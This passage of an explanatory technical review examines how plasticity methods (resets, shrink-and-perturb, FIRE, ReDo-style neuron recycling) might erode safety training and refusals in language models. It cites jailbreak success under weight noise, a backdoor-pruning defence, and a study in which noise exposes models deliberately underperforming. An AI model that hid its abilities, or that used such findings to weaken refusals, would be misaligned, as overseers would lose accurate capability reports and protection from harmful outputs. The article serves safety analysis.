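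3. The ensemble picks between the proposals at random, with probabilities that favour high value and low cost.

The probability of choosing proposal $k$ is

$$p_k = \kappa \, \frac{e^{\beta Q_k / Q_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j / Q_{\max}}} + (1 - \kappa) \, \frac{e^{-\beta C_k / C_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta C_j / C_{\max}}}$$

where $Q_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest estimates, $\beta$ sets how strongly the choice follows them and $\kappa$ sets the balance between value and cost. (The formula in the paper divides by $\beta$ where this one multiplies, but the team also tested $\beta = 0$, which would then be impossible.)

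The paper sets $\beta = 50$, which makes small differences in estimated cost decisive. If the older agent estimates costs of 18 and 20 for two actions, the cost term gives the riskier one a probability of less than 1%. As the fresh agent trains, its proposals improve and the ensemble chooses them more often.

However, the cost term can't rule out an action. If $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the fresh agent proposes an action that looks highly rewarding but dangerous, the value term gives that action almost all the weight, so the ensemble takes it about half the time. An engineer who wants a firm limit would have to exclude actions above a certain estimated cost before comparing the rest by value.

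Maheshwari and colleagues found that the ensemble doesn't fully prevent collapses even in ordinary tasks without a cost limit. With one update per step, its return still dropped sharply after resets, because a newly reset agent sometimes acts. Their method, AltNet, prevents this by using two networks. One acts while the other trains on the shared experience. At fixed intervals they swap roles, and the one that has just stopped acting is reset, so it trains for a full interval before it acts again.

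In four simulated robot tasks, AltNet avoided the drops in performance after resets. Its average return over all of training was about 12% higher than with ordinary resets and 6% higher than with the ensemble. The gain didn't come from having more weights, since two half-sized networks did about as well. But AltNet still depended on old data, and its performance fell noticeably when the team cut the buffer from a million steps to 400,000.

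AltNet also improved PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience and has no replay buffer. Ordinary resets made the PPO agent's performance collapse. AltNet nearly doubled the return of plain PPO, because the waiting network could learn from the active network's experience as it came in.

All of these tests measured return and none measured safety costs, but a network that earns high return may still act unsafely. In the earlier example, AltNet's inactive network would train on a buffer with no hazardous examples, and the active network would avoid hazards and so add none. The inactive network would then take over without having learned what to avoid, and the network that had learned this would be reset immediately.

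The ensemble would only postpone this problem. The older agent's cost critic would restrain the fresh agent until the older agent was itself reset. Both critics would then have learned from the same hazard-free data. Kim and colleagues probably didn't encounter this because their agents kept incurring costs throughout training, which added new examples of hazards to the buffer. Where such examples have run out, an engineer would need to restore them or keep a frozen copy of the original agent to evaluate later agents' actions.

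### What carries over to language models

The clearest lesson for language models is that after a reset, a model's restraint depends on the remaining training data. The surge in safety violations that Kim and colleagues observed is less relevant. Their robots had to act to learn, so every mistake during retraining counted as harm. A developer can retrain a language model offline and keep the old one in service until the new one passes its safety tests, much as AltNet keeps a freshly reset network in reserve. The main concern is then whether the finished model is safe, which can't be determined from the robot experiment.

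The fast recovery seen in reinforcement learning is even less likely for safe behaviour, because continued training on ordinary text does not penalise unsafe behaviour. Reinforcement learning on language models often uses only newly generated answers, as PPO does, so it has no replay buffer to relearn from. Klein and colleagues warn that full resets without a replay buffer risk catastrophic forgetting, although they may be workable if they are rare enough.

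Even without a reset, training on new data can weaken habits that the data don't exercise. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50,000 worked mathematics problems, then gave it multiple-choice questions with an instruction to reply only with a letter. The share of replies that broke this instruction rose from 11% to 64%, while accuracy only fell from 69.4% to 68.1%. The result concerns answer format rather than refusal of harmful requests, but it shows that a model can follow instructions less often with little change in its test scores.

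A full reset fails in continued pretraining and would discard what a language model learned in pretraining, so a partial reset is more realistic. Ren and colleagues tested something close to a partial reset. They trained language models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed, then fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in that training on mathematics, programming and general questions. Later checkpoints learned these tasks more slowly but showed no similar decline on biomedical text.

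They traced part of the problem to the readout, the final layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. During training, the error signal has to pass back through the readout to reach the rest of the network. If $g$ is the error signal at the output and $W$ is the readout matrix, the share that gets through is

$$R = \text{average of } \frac{\|W^\top g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

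This ratio fell for the three unfamiliar tasks as training went on. When the team restored the readout to its original values before fine-tuning, the models recovered part of their ability to learn. Restoring the last four layers as well added only a modest gain. Restoring the readout helped more when the ratio had fallen further (a rank correlation of 0.83).

Ren and colleagues present this as a way to diagnose the problem rather than fix deployed models, because they had not worked out how to preserve what the model had learned during the long training run. They also restored old values instead of using random ones. Resetting the readout to random values would be far more disruptive, since the model would have to relearn how to produce words.

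For a safety-trained model, the effect would depend on when the old values were saved. Restoring a readout from before safety training would remove that layer's share of the safety update, while restoring one from just afterwards would keep it. Neither choice guarantees that refusals survive, because the layers beneath have since changed and may no longer match the restored readout. Some models also use the same matrix to represent input tokens, so restoring it would change how they process a harmful request as well as how they reply.

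## Shrinking and perturbing all the weights

A reset discards the chosen weights completely. Shrink-and-perturb keeps part of every weight and adds random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta + \sigma\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much of each old weight the method keeps, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\varepsilon$ is a fresh random number for each weight. With $\lambda = 0$ the method becomes a full reset, and with $\lambda = 1$ it only adds noise.

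Ash and Adams proposed the method in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). A network that trains on part of a dataset and then on all of it learns faster than a fresh network but ends up less accurate on new examples, and they wanted to keep the speed without losing accuracy. They note that shrinking and perturbing at every step would resemble strong, noisy weight decay. But networks trained with heavy weight decay still had the accuracy problem, and shrink-and-perturb reduced it even in those networks, so smaller weights can't fully explain why the method works.

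### Choosing the two settings

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, compared their own method with shrink-and-perturb on 57 Atari games. They tried $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and $\sigma$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and intervened either once or three times. The best combination was $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, applied three times. This was the weakest disturbance they tried, with no shrinking, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of an untreated agent. They tentatively suggest that the agent could not recover quickly because the replay buffer held only the latest 4 million of 200 million frames. They tested no $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 1, so their results don't rule out a benefit from mild shrinking.

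The method did better in agents that learn only from fresh experience. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained agents with PPO in ten rounds and changed the task between rounds. They multiplied the old weights by $1 - \beta$ and added newly drawn weights multiplied by $\beta$. A "soft" version does this after every gradient step with $\beta$ set to one millionth. It gave the best results when combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard range.

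Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, tuned shrink-and-perturb for a language model with about 100 million parameters, and the best settings were far more drastic:

| Study | Task | Old weights kept | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikishin, Oh and colleagues | Atari games | 100%, plus slight noise | Three times | No significant gain |
| Juliani and Ash | Small game worlds | 50% | At each change of task | Less plasticity loss |
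| Juliani and Ash | Small game worlds | 99.9999% | Every gradient step | Best, with layer normalisation |
| Han, Park and colleagues | Language model | 20% or 50% | Once | Better than no intervention |

An engineer therefore can't copy a setting from one study to another. In the soft version, the small shrinkage at each step builds up. After 100,000 steps, a weight that receives no gradient has lost about 10% of its size. Each step draws new noise, so the noise mostly cancels out and adds up to only about 0.03% of the size of a newly initialised weight. The soft version is thus close to ordinary weight decay of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.00001, and it carries the same risk of shrinking weights that the model uses only for harmful requests.

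None of these studies measured restraint. In one of the game worlds, agents gained a point for collecting a blue jewel and lost one for a red jewel, so they did learn to avoid something. But Juliani and Ash report only the total reward, and agents still lost a point for each red jewel after every intervention, which would have retrained any lost avoidance.

### Why noise does not simply reverse safety training

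Suppose a model has a billion weights, its safety update is 1% of the weight norm, and an engineer adds noise equal to 10% of the weight norm. The noise is ten times as large as the update, so it might seem certain to wipe the update out. But the noise points in a random direction. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random vector typically has only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any given line. Along the safety update, the noise therefore amounts to

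$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{10^9}} \approx 0.0000032$$

of the weight norm, or about 0.03% of the update. It is also as likely to strengthen the update as to weaken it. Shrinking doesn't reverse the update either. It turns $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta$ into $\lambda\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\Delta$, in which the update is still 1% of the weights.

The rest of the noise, which is nearly all of it, could garble the computation that refusals depend on. The risk is lower when the safety update is concentrated in a few directions. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Noise spreads over all directions, so it changes the output for a unit-length input by only about 1/64 of the noise's norm (64 is the square root of 4,096). A safety update that acts on a single direction changes the output by its full norm for inputs along that direction. Noise with ten times the update's norm would then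 have only 16% of the update's effect on those inputs. If the update were spread evenly over about 40 directions, the two effects would be equal. Noise also accumulates from layer to layer. A model could therefore keep refusing under noise much larger than its safety update, but still fail once the noise grows large enough.

Shrinking disturbs a language model even without noise, because the model's parts don't all scale alike. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the attention scores fall to 64% of their former size, since they depend on the product of two shrunken matrices, and the model spreads its attention more evenly. In Llama-style models, the output of a feed-forward layer depends on three matrices and falls to roughly half. The token embeddings fall only to 80%. The published noise tests on aligned models leave $\lambda$ at 1, so the effect of shrinking on refusals is unknown.

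To compare a planned intervention with those tests, an engineer can work out the noise as a fraction of the surviving weights:

$$r = \frac{\sigma\,\|\varepsilon\|}{\lambda\,\|\theta\|}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and noise equal to 10% of the original norm, $r$ is 0.125. Blending in fresh weights produces much larger values. If the fresh weights are about as large as the old ones and unrelated to them, a half-and-half blend has an $r$ of 1, and keeping only 20% of the old weights gives 4. When independent noise of the same size is added repeatedly, the total grows with the square root of the number of additions, so adding 10% noise three times gives about 17%.

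### A basin with a steep edge

Peng and colleagues mapped the safety basin and its step-like edge in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They made the noise proportional to the norm of each layer, so their scale is comparable with $r$. Once the noise exceeded half the weight norm, every model was completely broken. The half-and-half blend above moves the weights twice that far. The comparison is rough, because shrink-and-perturb is normally followed by further training, which can repair some of the damage.

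They also turned the basin into a score called VISAGE. For movement along one random line, it is

$$\text{VISAGE} = \text{average of } \big(100 - \text{ASR}(\alpha)\big), \qquad -0.5 \le \alpha \le 0.5$$

where $\alpha$ is the distance moved as a fraction of the weight norm and ASR is the attack success rate in percent. The average covers only points where the rate is below 100. Results varied little between directions, so they averaged over three. The score picks up differences that an ordinary safety test misses. On 520 harmful prompts, the undisturbed models all had attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5%. Llama 2 had the lowest rate, but Llama 3 had the highest VISAGE score, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna.

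VISAGE is less suited to planning an intervention. Taken literally, its definition averages only over points where safety has not failed completely, so a narrow basin with steep sides could score as well as a wide one. Someone about to add noise needs to know how far the weights are from the edge of the basin, and should record that distance separately.

Peng and colleagues also found that adding slight noise to a model's weights made existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's refusals) much less successful. But an attacker can write new jailbreaks for the changed model, so a tester who reuses the old ones may wrongly conclude that the intervention made the model safer.

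Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The basins grow with model size. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a smooth slope instead of a basin, so results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

Their work also helps explain the steep edge. Performance stayed flat and then collapsed when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but it changed smoothly when they used the probabilities the model assigned to answers. The probability a model assigns to refusing can therefore fall steadily while its refusal rate stays the same, until complying becomes more likely. An engineer who tracks that probability as well as the refusal rate could see the edge approaching.

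### A gradual rise in the same model

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, also added noise to Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of the four models that Peng's team had tested, and saw no step. They measured general ability by accuracy on 11 standard tasks and by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. They judged replies to harmful requests in three ways: with HarmBench's classifier, which looks for replies that actually carry out the request, with the Llama Guard safety classifier, and by searching for refusal phrases. The last three columns give the attack success rate by each method:

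| Change to the weights | Perplexity | Accuracy | HarmBench | Llama Guard | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Noise, level 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |

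The two results may be compatible, because the noise might not have been strong enough to make safety break down sharply. Liu and colleagues gave the same model 100 further steps of safety training and tested that version up to level 3. Between levels 2 and 3, its attack success rate rose from 10.7% to 38.0% as judged by Llama Guard, and from 14.7% to 32.3% as measured by refusal phrases. This rise is much steeper than any in the table, though the final rates are still well short of total failure.

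They also scaled the noise differently, adding the same absolute amount to every parameter, so layers with small weights were perturbed proportionally more. (The levels are evidently multiples of some smaller unit, since noise with a standard deviation of 1 would swamp the weights of any language model.) The rule that Nikishin, Oh and colleagues used on Atari also adds the same amount everywhere, whereas blending in freshly initialised weights usually scales the noise to the layer. An engineer should therefore test with noise that follows the same rule as the planned intervention.

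The prompts may also explain some of the difference. Llama 3 has no default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), so Peng and colleagues gave it Llama 2's, which contains safety instructions. They found that this prompt made every model safer, including perturbed versions inside the basin. It may have kept the refusal rate steady up to a higher noise level. Without such a prompt, the model is probably close to undecided between refusing and complying with some requests, and a little noise is enough to change its response.

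The choice of judge can reverse the result. In the Llama model with extra safety training, the HarmBench rate fell slightly between levels 2 and 3, from 12.0% to 11.3%, while the rates from the other two judges more than doubled. This can happen because a broken model neither refuses nor gives useful help. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Qwen2 7B to 4 bits, which raised its perplexity from 7.6 to over 3,200, so it could no longer produce sensible text. Its attack success rate was 0% according to HarmBench, 72% according to Llama Guard and 100% according to the search for refusal phrases. Peng's team relied on refusal phrases, but reports that its models still wrote fluently when the attack success rate was high, so the steep edge isn't just an effect of counting gibberish as compliance.

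### Whether safety fails before general ability

The evidence doesn't support using a drop in general ability as an early warning of safety loss, because general ability doesn't always fail first. Chen and colleagues found that the safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin in a Llama and a Qwen model, but much narrower in a Mistral model. The Mistral model would lose its refusals while still doing well on a general test. In the Llama model that Liu and colleagues tested, damage to safety and to general ability appeared at the lowest noise level and grew together.

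The last row of their table is more worrying. Rounding the weights to 4 bits did less general damage than the weakest noise, by both perplexity and accuracy, but it raised the attack success rate more, to 21.0% on HarmBench compared with 14.7% for the noise. Rounding is a structured change that depends on the weights, and so are several plasticity-restoring methods. Tests with random noise may therefore underestimate how much these methods weaken refusals for a given loss of ability.

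Tice and colleagues (2025) found that adding noise to a model's weights can also reveal abilities that the model had learned to hide by deliberately underperforming. When a model refuses or deliberately underperforms, it holds back something it can do, so the same noise could plausibly weaken both behaviors. Shrink-and-perturb might then remove deliberate underperformance, but an engineer would have to test for it before and after, and couldn't assume that refusals survived.

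### Preparing a model for noise

More safety training beforehand seems to help. Liu and colleagues added 100 steps, which cut the attack success rate at noise level 2 from 16.7% to 12.0% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 10.7% by Llama Guard. Part of this drop comes from a better starting point, since the rates without noise also fell. The extra training also made the model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity without noise from 8.3 to 9.4.

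They then tried to make the refusals themselves more robust. Their method, zeroth-order refinement, moves the weights a small distance $\beta$ in a random direction $v$ and the same distance the opposite way, compares the safety loss $f$ at the two points, and estimates the gradient as

$$\frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

Because the estimate comes from disturbed copies of the model, training on it should favour weights that remain safe when changed slightly. Ten steps of this training helped noticeably against rounding but made no difference against noise at level 2. A version that concentrated on the most sensitive layers slightly improved two measures and slightly worsened the third. Ordinary safety training was more useful preparation for shrink-and-perturb.

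Chen and colleagues added noise throughout pretraining, computing each gradient at randomly disturbed weights. In a small GPT-2 model, this widened the basins, and the model lost less of its earlier ability during later fine-tuning. They did not test whether refusals also survive fine-tuning better, and a developer would have to repeat pretraining to use the method on an existing model.

### FIRE: moving to the nearest orthonormal weights

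Shrink-and-perturb requires a compromise, since mild settings may not restore plasticity and strong ones erase knowledge. FIRE replaces the random noise with a calculated change. A weight matrix $W$ stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. In an orthonormal matrix they all equal 1, which is the same as saying that $W^\top W = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Han, Park and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that matrices close to this condition limit the curvature of the loss, keep feature rank high and prevent dormant neurons. They therefore look for the orthonormal matrix closest to the current one:

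$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \|W - \widetilde W\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widetilde W^\top \widetilde W = I$$

The solution has a simple formula:

$$\widetilde W = W\,(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

It keeps the directions that the matrix has learned and makes it stretch them all equally. Computing the formula exactly is expensive, so FIRE divides $W$ by its norm and then repeatedly applies

$$X \leftarrow 1.5\,X - 0.5\,X X^\top X$$

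Each pass replaces every singular value $s$ with $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, which brings it closer to 1. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Very small values grow by only about 50% per pass, so they are still well below 1 after a few passes. A final rescaling adjusts for the shape of the matrix.

The team tested FIRE on the same small language model, GPT-0.1B. They first trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then on a mixture of those articles and web pages from OpenWebText. They started the second stage from either the best first-stage checkpoint or the one at 30,000 or 60,000 steps. Without intervention, the longer the model had trained in the first stage, the worse it did in the second. FIRE gave the lowest error from all three starting points, with no tuning. Shrink-and-perturb came second, even though the team tuned it separately for each checkpoint.

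A full reset did worse than no intervention, although the gap narrowed as the first stage grew longer. The team concludes that losing everything the model had learned outweighed the benefit of restored plasticity. In much of reinforcement learning, by contrast, full resets often help. The poor result here is a good reason to avoid them in language models, whatever their effect on safety.

FIRE's success also depended on old data, because the second stage still included the Wikipedia articles and the model could relearn anything the intervention had damaged. The team calls this access to past data the main limitation. They also did not test larger models or fine-tuning. For a safety-trained model, the equivalent would be to keep refusal examples in the training mixture, which nobody appears to have tried with FIRE.

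### Closeness is not a measure of safety

FIRE measures "stability" by how little the weights move, and describes a small movement as preserving what the network has learned. There are several reasons not to take this as reassurance about safety training.

The nearest orthonormal matrix may still be far from the original. For a large square matrix of random numbers, the distance is about 53% of the matrix's own norm, even after the best possible rescaling. This is many times the size of a typical safety update, and about the distance at which random noise had broken all of Peng's models. FIRE's change is far from random and does much less damage to performance than the noise did, but it is still large.

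FIRE could weaken refusals. According to Jain and colleagues, safety training works partly by pushing unsafe inputs into directions that the feed-forward weights map to zero. FIRE raises small singular values, so it would amplify directions that the weights had mapped close to zero. Singular values of exactly zero would stay at zero, but a trained matrix is unlikely to have many. This is an inference from the two mechanisms, and a test could prove it wrong. In image models, the FIRE team applied the method only to the query and key matrices of the attention layers, because changing the feed-forward layers brought no clear benefit. The same restriction in a language model would avoid this risk.

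How far the weights move is also a poor guide to the damage in general. Subtracting the safety update removes all the safety training, yet in the earlier example it moves the weights by only 1% of their norm. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in each of their models and found that even a very short move along it destroyed every ability they measured. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples gave another harmful direction. Moving along it made refusals collapse quickly but left mathematics and coding intact.

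Chen and colleagues did prove a guarantee based on distance, for a version of the model that averages over random noise of size $\sigma$. If that version scores $p$ on a safety test, then after the weights move a distance $D$ it still scores at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed score drops to 50% once $D$ reaches $1.28\,\sigma$. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise itself has a length of about $84{,}000\,\sigma$. The guarantee therefore covers a distance some 65,000 times shorter than the random moves that the model tolerates, and no intervention large enough to restore plasticity would come close to staying within it.

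## Recycling idle neurons

Resets and shrink-and-perturb change useful and useless weights alike. Neuron recycling is more precise in principle, because it reinitialises only neurons that appear to be idle. But in a safety-trained model, a neuron may be idle on ordinary data because it responds only to harmful requests, which ordinary data rarely contain.

### How ReDo works

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the share of dormant neurons kept growing as agents learned to play Atari games. They attribute this mainly to the agents' constantly changing learning targets. In an image classifier, dormancy fell while the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time the team shuffled them. Dormant neurons in the agents tended to stay dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agents' scores.

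ReDo, short for recycling dormant neurons, puts this unused capacity back to work. It gives each neuron $i$ a dormancy score

$$s_i = \frac{\text{average of } |h_i(x)| \text{ over the inputs } x}{\text{the same average, taken over all neurons in the layer}}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$. A neuron of average activity scores 1. At regular intervals, ReDo does the following:

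1. It scores every neuron on a small batch of data.
2. It picks out the neurons that score no more than a threshold $\tau$ and gives them new random incoming weights, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training.
3. It sets the outgoing weights of those neurons to zero.

For the Atari agents, the team ran ReDo every 1,000 steps on batches of 64. They set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.025 for the standard agent and to 0.1 for agents that reused old data more heavily. For robot tasks, they used batches of 256 and set $\tau$ to zero. In Atari, ReDo prevented the collapse that heavy data reuse caused, and it did better than periodic layer resets or weight decay. In the robot tasks, ReDo did not clearly help, but the other two methods usually lowered performance.

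The third step keeps the disruption small. Neuron $i$ contributes $h_i(x)\,w_i$ to the next layer, where $w_i$ stands for its outgoing weights. Setting those weights to zero therefore changes the next layer's input by

$$-\,h_i(x)\,w_i$$

Recycling a neuron leaves the network's output unchanged only for inputs on which the neuron was silent. With $\tau = 0$, ReDo preserves the output on every input in the scoring batch, but an input outside the batch might have activated the neuron. With a higher threshold, the output can shift slightly even within the batch.

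Sokar and colleagues also tested whether the choice of neurons matters. They recycled equal numbers of either the least active, the most active or randomly chosen neurons, starting at 10% of the network and tapering to zero. Recycling active or random neurons made performance collapse. Low activity is therefore a good sign that a neuron contributes little to the average game score. But the method could have recycled a neuron that mattered in one game state out of 10,000 without visibly changing that average.

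### A neuron that matters only for rare inputs

Suppose a neuron helps a model recognise a dangerous kind of request. It fires on 1 input in 10,000, with an activation of 20, in a layer where the average activation is 1. Its own average activation is

$$\frac{20}{10{,}000} = 0.002$$

so its dormancy score is 0.002, far below a threshold of 0.025. About 97.5% of batches of 256 contain no input that activates it, and in those batches it scores exactly zero. If a batch does contain one such input, the score rises to $20/256$, or about 0.08. That is enough to save the neuron at a threshold of 0.025 but not at 0.1. And the neuron has to pass every check, so it is unlikely to last long.

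When ReDo recycles a neuron that fires on only one input in 10,000, nothing changes on the other inputs. On that one input, the next layer loses a contribution that may be 20 times the usual size. Tests of general ability would almost certainly miss this loss.

Larger batches don't solve the problem, because the neuron's average score settles at 0.002, and it would have to fire on at least 1 input in 800 to score above 0.025. Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant neurons with batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024, but this is weak evidence about rare inputs, since even a batch of 1,024 would miss this neuron's inputs 90% of the time. A threshold of exactly zero would protect the neuron better. An engineer who scored it on 46,000 inputs would have a 99% chance of seeing it fire at least once, and ReDo would then not reset it. However, a threshold of 0.1 gave better performance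 than zero in the Atari experiments.

All this is an argument from how the method works. Nobody appears to have observed ReDo removing a refusal.

The closest real case comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and later sets off with a special input, called a trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a face-recognition network in which the trigger activated neurons that were dormant on clean images. The defence removes the neurons least active on clean images first, which is essentially ReDo's ranking. It starts with neurons that nothing activates, then removes those that only the trigger activates, and the backdoor stops working. When removal stopped after accuracy on clean images had dropped by more than 4%, the resulting networks were immune to the attack.

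Removing neurons that are idle on ordinary inputs can therefore delete a rarely used behaviour with little loss of ordinary performance. Refusal may be harder to delete than a backdoor. A backdoor responds to one fixed trigger, while a model refuses many kinds of request and probably relies partly on neurons that also respond to harmless text about weapons, drugs or crime. Several neurons may also have much the same function in refusal.

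An experiment on an open chat model could settle much of this. Researchers would score its neurons on ordinary text and again on harmful requests, then recycle three groups of equal size in separate copies:

- neurons that are idle on ordinary text but active on harmful requests
- neurons that are idle on both
- neurons chosen at random

Researchers would measure the attack success rate and general ability right after recycling each group, and again after further training on ordinary data. If the argument is right, recycling the first group should raise the attack success rate far more than recycling the second, with little difference in general ability. If the two groups gave similar results, refusal in that model would not depend on such neurons.

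### How other selection rules treat the same neuron

Several methods replace ReDo's score with a different measure of usefulness. Continual backpropagation, from *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), keeps a running score of each neuron's utility:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1 - \eta)\,|h_i| \sum |w_i|$$

Here $\eta$ sets how slowly the score changes. The sum is the total size of the neuron's outgoing weights, so large weights can make up for low activity. But the neuron in the example is only 0.002 times as active as average, so its outgoing weights would need to be 500 times the usual size to give it average utility.

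At every step, continual backpropagation replaces a small fraction of the lowest-utility neurons in each layer. It exempts recently replaced neurons until they have had enough updates to show whether they are useful, but a neuron from safety training would have lost that exemption long ago. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) used a replacement rate of 0.0001. Over 10,000 steps, that rate produces roughly as many replacements as there are neurons in the layer, though some neurons may be replaced several times. ReDo stops recycling when no neuron falls below its threshold, whereas continual backpropagation keeps replacing neurons however active the layer is. When Sokar and colleagues tested the two methods' criteria for choosing neurons on the same recycling schedule, the criteria performed about equally well.

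Utility-based perturbed gradient descent scores individual weights by how much the loss would rise without them. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) then updates each weight $w$ as

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(g + \xi)(1 - u)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the gradient, $\xi$ is random noise and $u$ is the weight's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight with a utility of 1 doesn't move at all, even if the new data push it to change. This could actively protect refusals, provided that examples of them keep appearing in the training data. Without such examples, the loss would not depend on the neuron's weights, so their utility would be low and the noise would gradually scramble them.

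Self-normalised resets judge each neuron against its own history. Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, count how many examples have passed since a neuron last fired. They reset it if a gap that long would be very unlikely given its usual firing rate. With a cut-off of 5%, a neuron that normally fires on 1 input in 10,000 can stay silent for

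$$\frac{\ln 20}{1/10{,}000} \approx 30{,}000$$

examples before the method resets it. A neuron that fires on half of all inputs gets only about five. Farias and Jozefiak proved that, in a simplified model, giving every neuron the same allowed gap can lead to far more errors when firing rates differ widely.

This is the only one of these rules that deliberately allows for rare firing, but the allowance is limited. Under the method's own assumptions, each gap has a 5% chance of exceeding the cut-off by luck, so a healthy neuron has about an even chance of being reset by mistake within 14 gaps. The method also estimates the usual firing rate from a recent window, which may contain too few firings for a good estimate. If the new training data contain no dangerous requests, the method will treat the neuron as dead after about 30,000 examples.

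### Gradients have a blind spot of their own

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose ReGraMa in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*. It works like ReDo but replaces the average activation, which shows what a neuron does now, with the average size of the gradient, which shows how strongly training is still changing the neuron. They found that in a network with residual connections and normalisation, ReDo reset many neurons that were still receiving strong gradients and missed others that had stopped learning.

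ReGraMa would reset the neuron in the example. The team proved that in a plain network with ReLU activations (which output zero for any negative input), a neuron that is silent on all the data also has a gradient score of zero. If the example neuron received an average-sized gradient on 1 input in 10,000 and none on the rest, it would score 0.0001. ReGraMa's usual threshold is 0.01, so the gradient on that one input would have to be 100 times the average for the neuron to avoid a reset.

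The gradient for a neuron that supports refusals will probably be much smaller than average, because a behaviour that the model has already learned well produces little gradient. When a language model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the error signal is roughly proportional to $1 - p$. If the model begins a refusal with 99.9% confidence, the signal is about 0.001. On ordinary text where the correct token has a probability of 50%, the signal is 0.5, or 500 times as large. A gradient rule could therefore classify a neuron as useless because the behaviour it supports is so reliable.

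Small gradients don't always mean something is wrong. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, show that as a replay buffer grows over $k$ rounds, the gradient from each new round of data shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. ReGraMa compares each neuron's gradient with the layer's average, which corrects for a decline across the whole layer but not for the difference in gradient between a behaviour the model has mastered and one it is still learning.

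*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He and Liu, 2025) introduces ReSiN, a method that resets a neuron only if both its activation and its gradient are small. ReSiN uses the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss, so a neuron that supports a well-learned refusal can still count as active if the scoring data include a request that activates it. Without such requests, both measures would be small and ReSiN would reset the neuron. He and Liu acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as dormant depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

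*PRIME* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often the two signs disagree. It studied a small network that controls three simulated drones providing emergency phone coverage. In one layer, about 45% of neurons had low activation but only about 17% had low gradients, so an activation rule would have reset many neurons that were still learning. The size of the gap depends on the thresholds, and the one for activation was high. Any neuron below half the layer's average activation counted as dormant, a threshold 20 times as high as ReDo's lower setting.

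The table shows what each method would probably do to the example neuron, first when the data contain no dangerous requests and then when 1 input in 10,000 activates it.

| Method | No dangerous requests | 1 input in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ReDo | Recycles it | Almost certainly recycles it |
| Continual backpropagation | Recycles it | Recycles it unless its outgoing weights are huge |
| Utility-based perturbation | Scrambles it gradually | May protect it for a while after each firing |
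| Self-normalised resets | Recycles it after about 30,000 examples | Usually spares it, with a 5% risk per gap |
| ReGraMa | Recycles it | Recycles it unless its gradient is very large |
| ReSiN | Recycles it | Probably recycles it |

### Scoring neurons on dangerous inputs

None of these rules can protect a neuron that the scoring data never activates. The practical remedy is to include harmful requests, and the refusals that should follow, in that data.

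Qiu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the choice of inputs affects which neurons count as dormant. They scored a network shared by three drones separately on each drone's observations. In the layers that choose actions, 5% to 18% of neurons were dormant for at least one drone but not for all three. The network had only 32 neurons per layer and the drones all did similar work, so the figures may not carry over to a language model.

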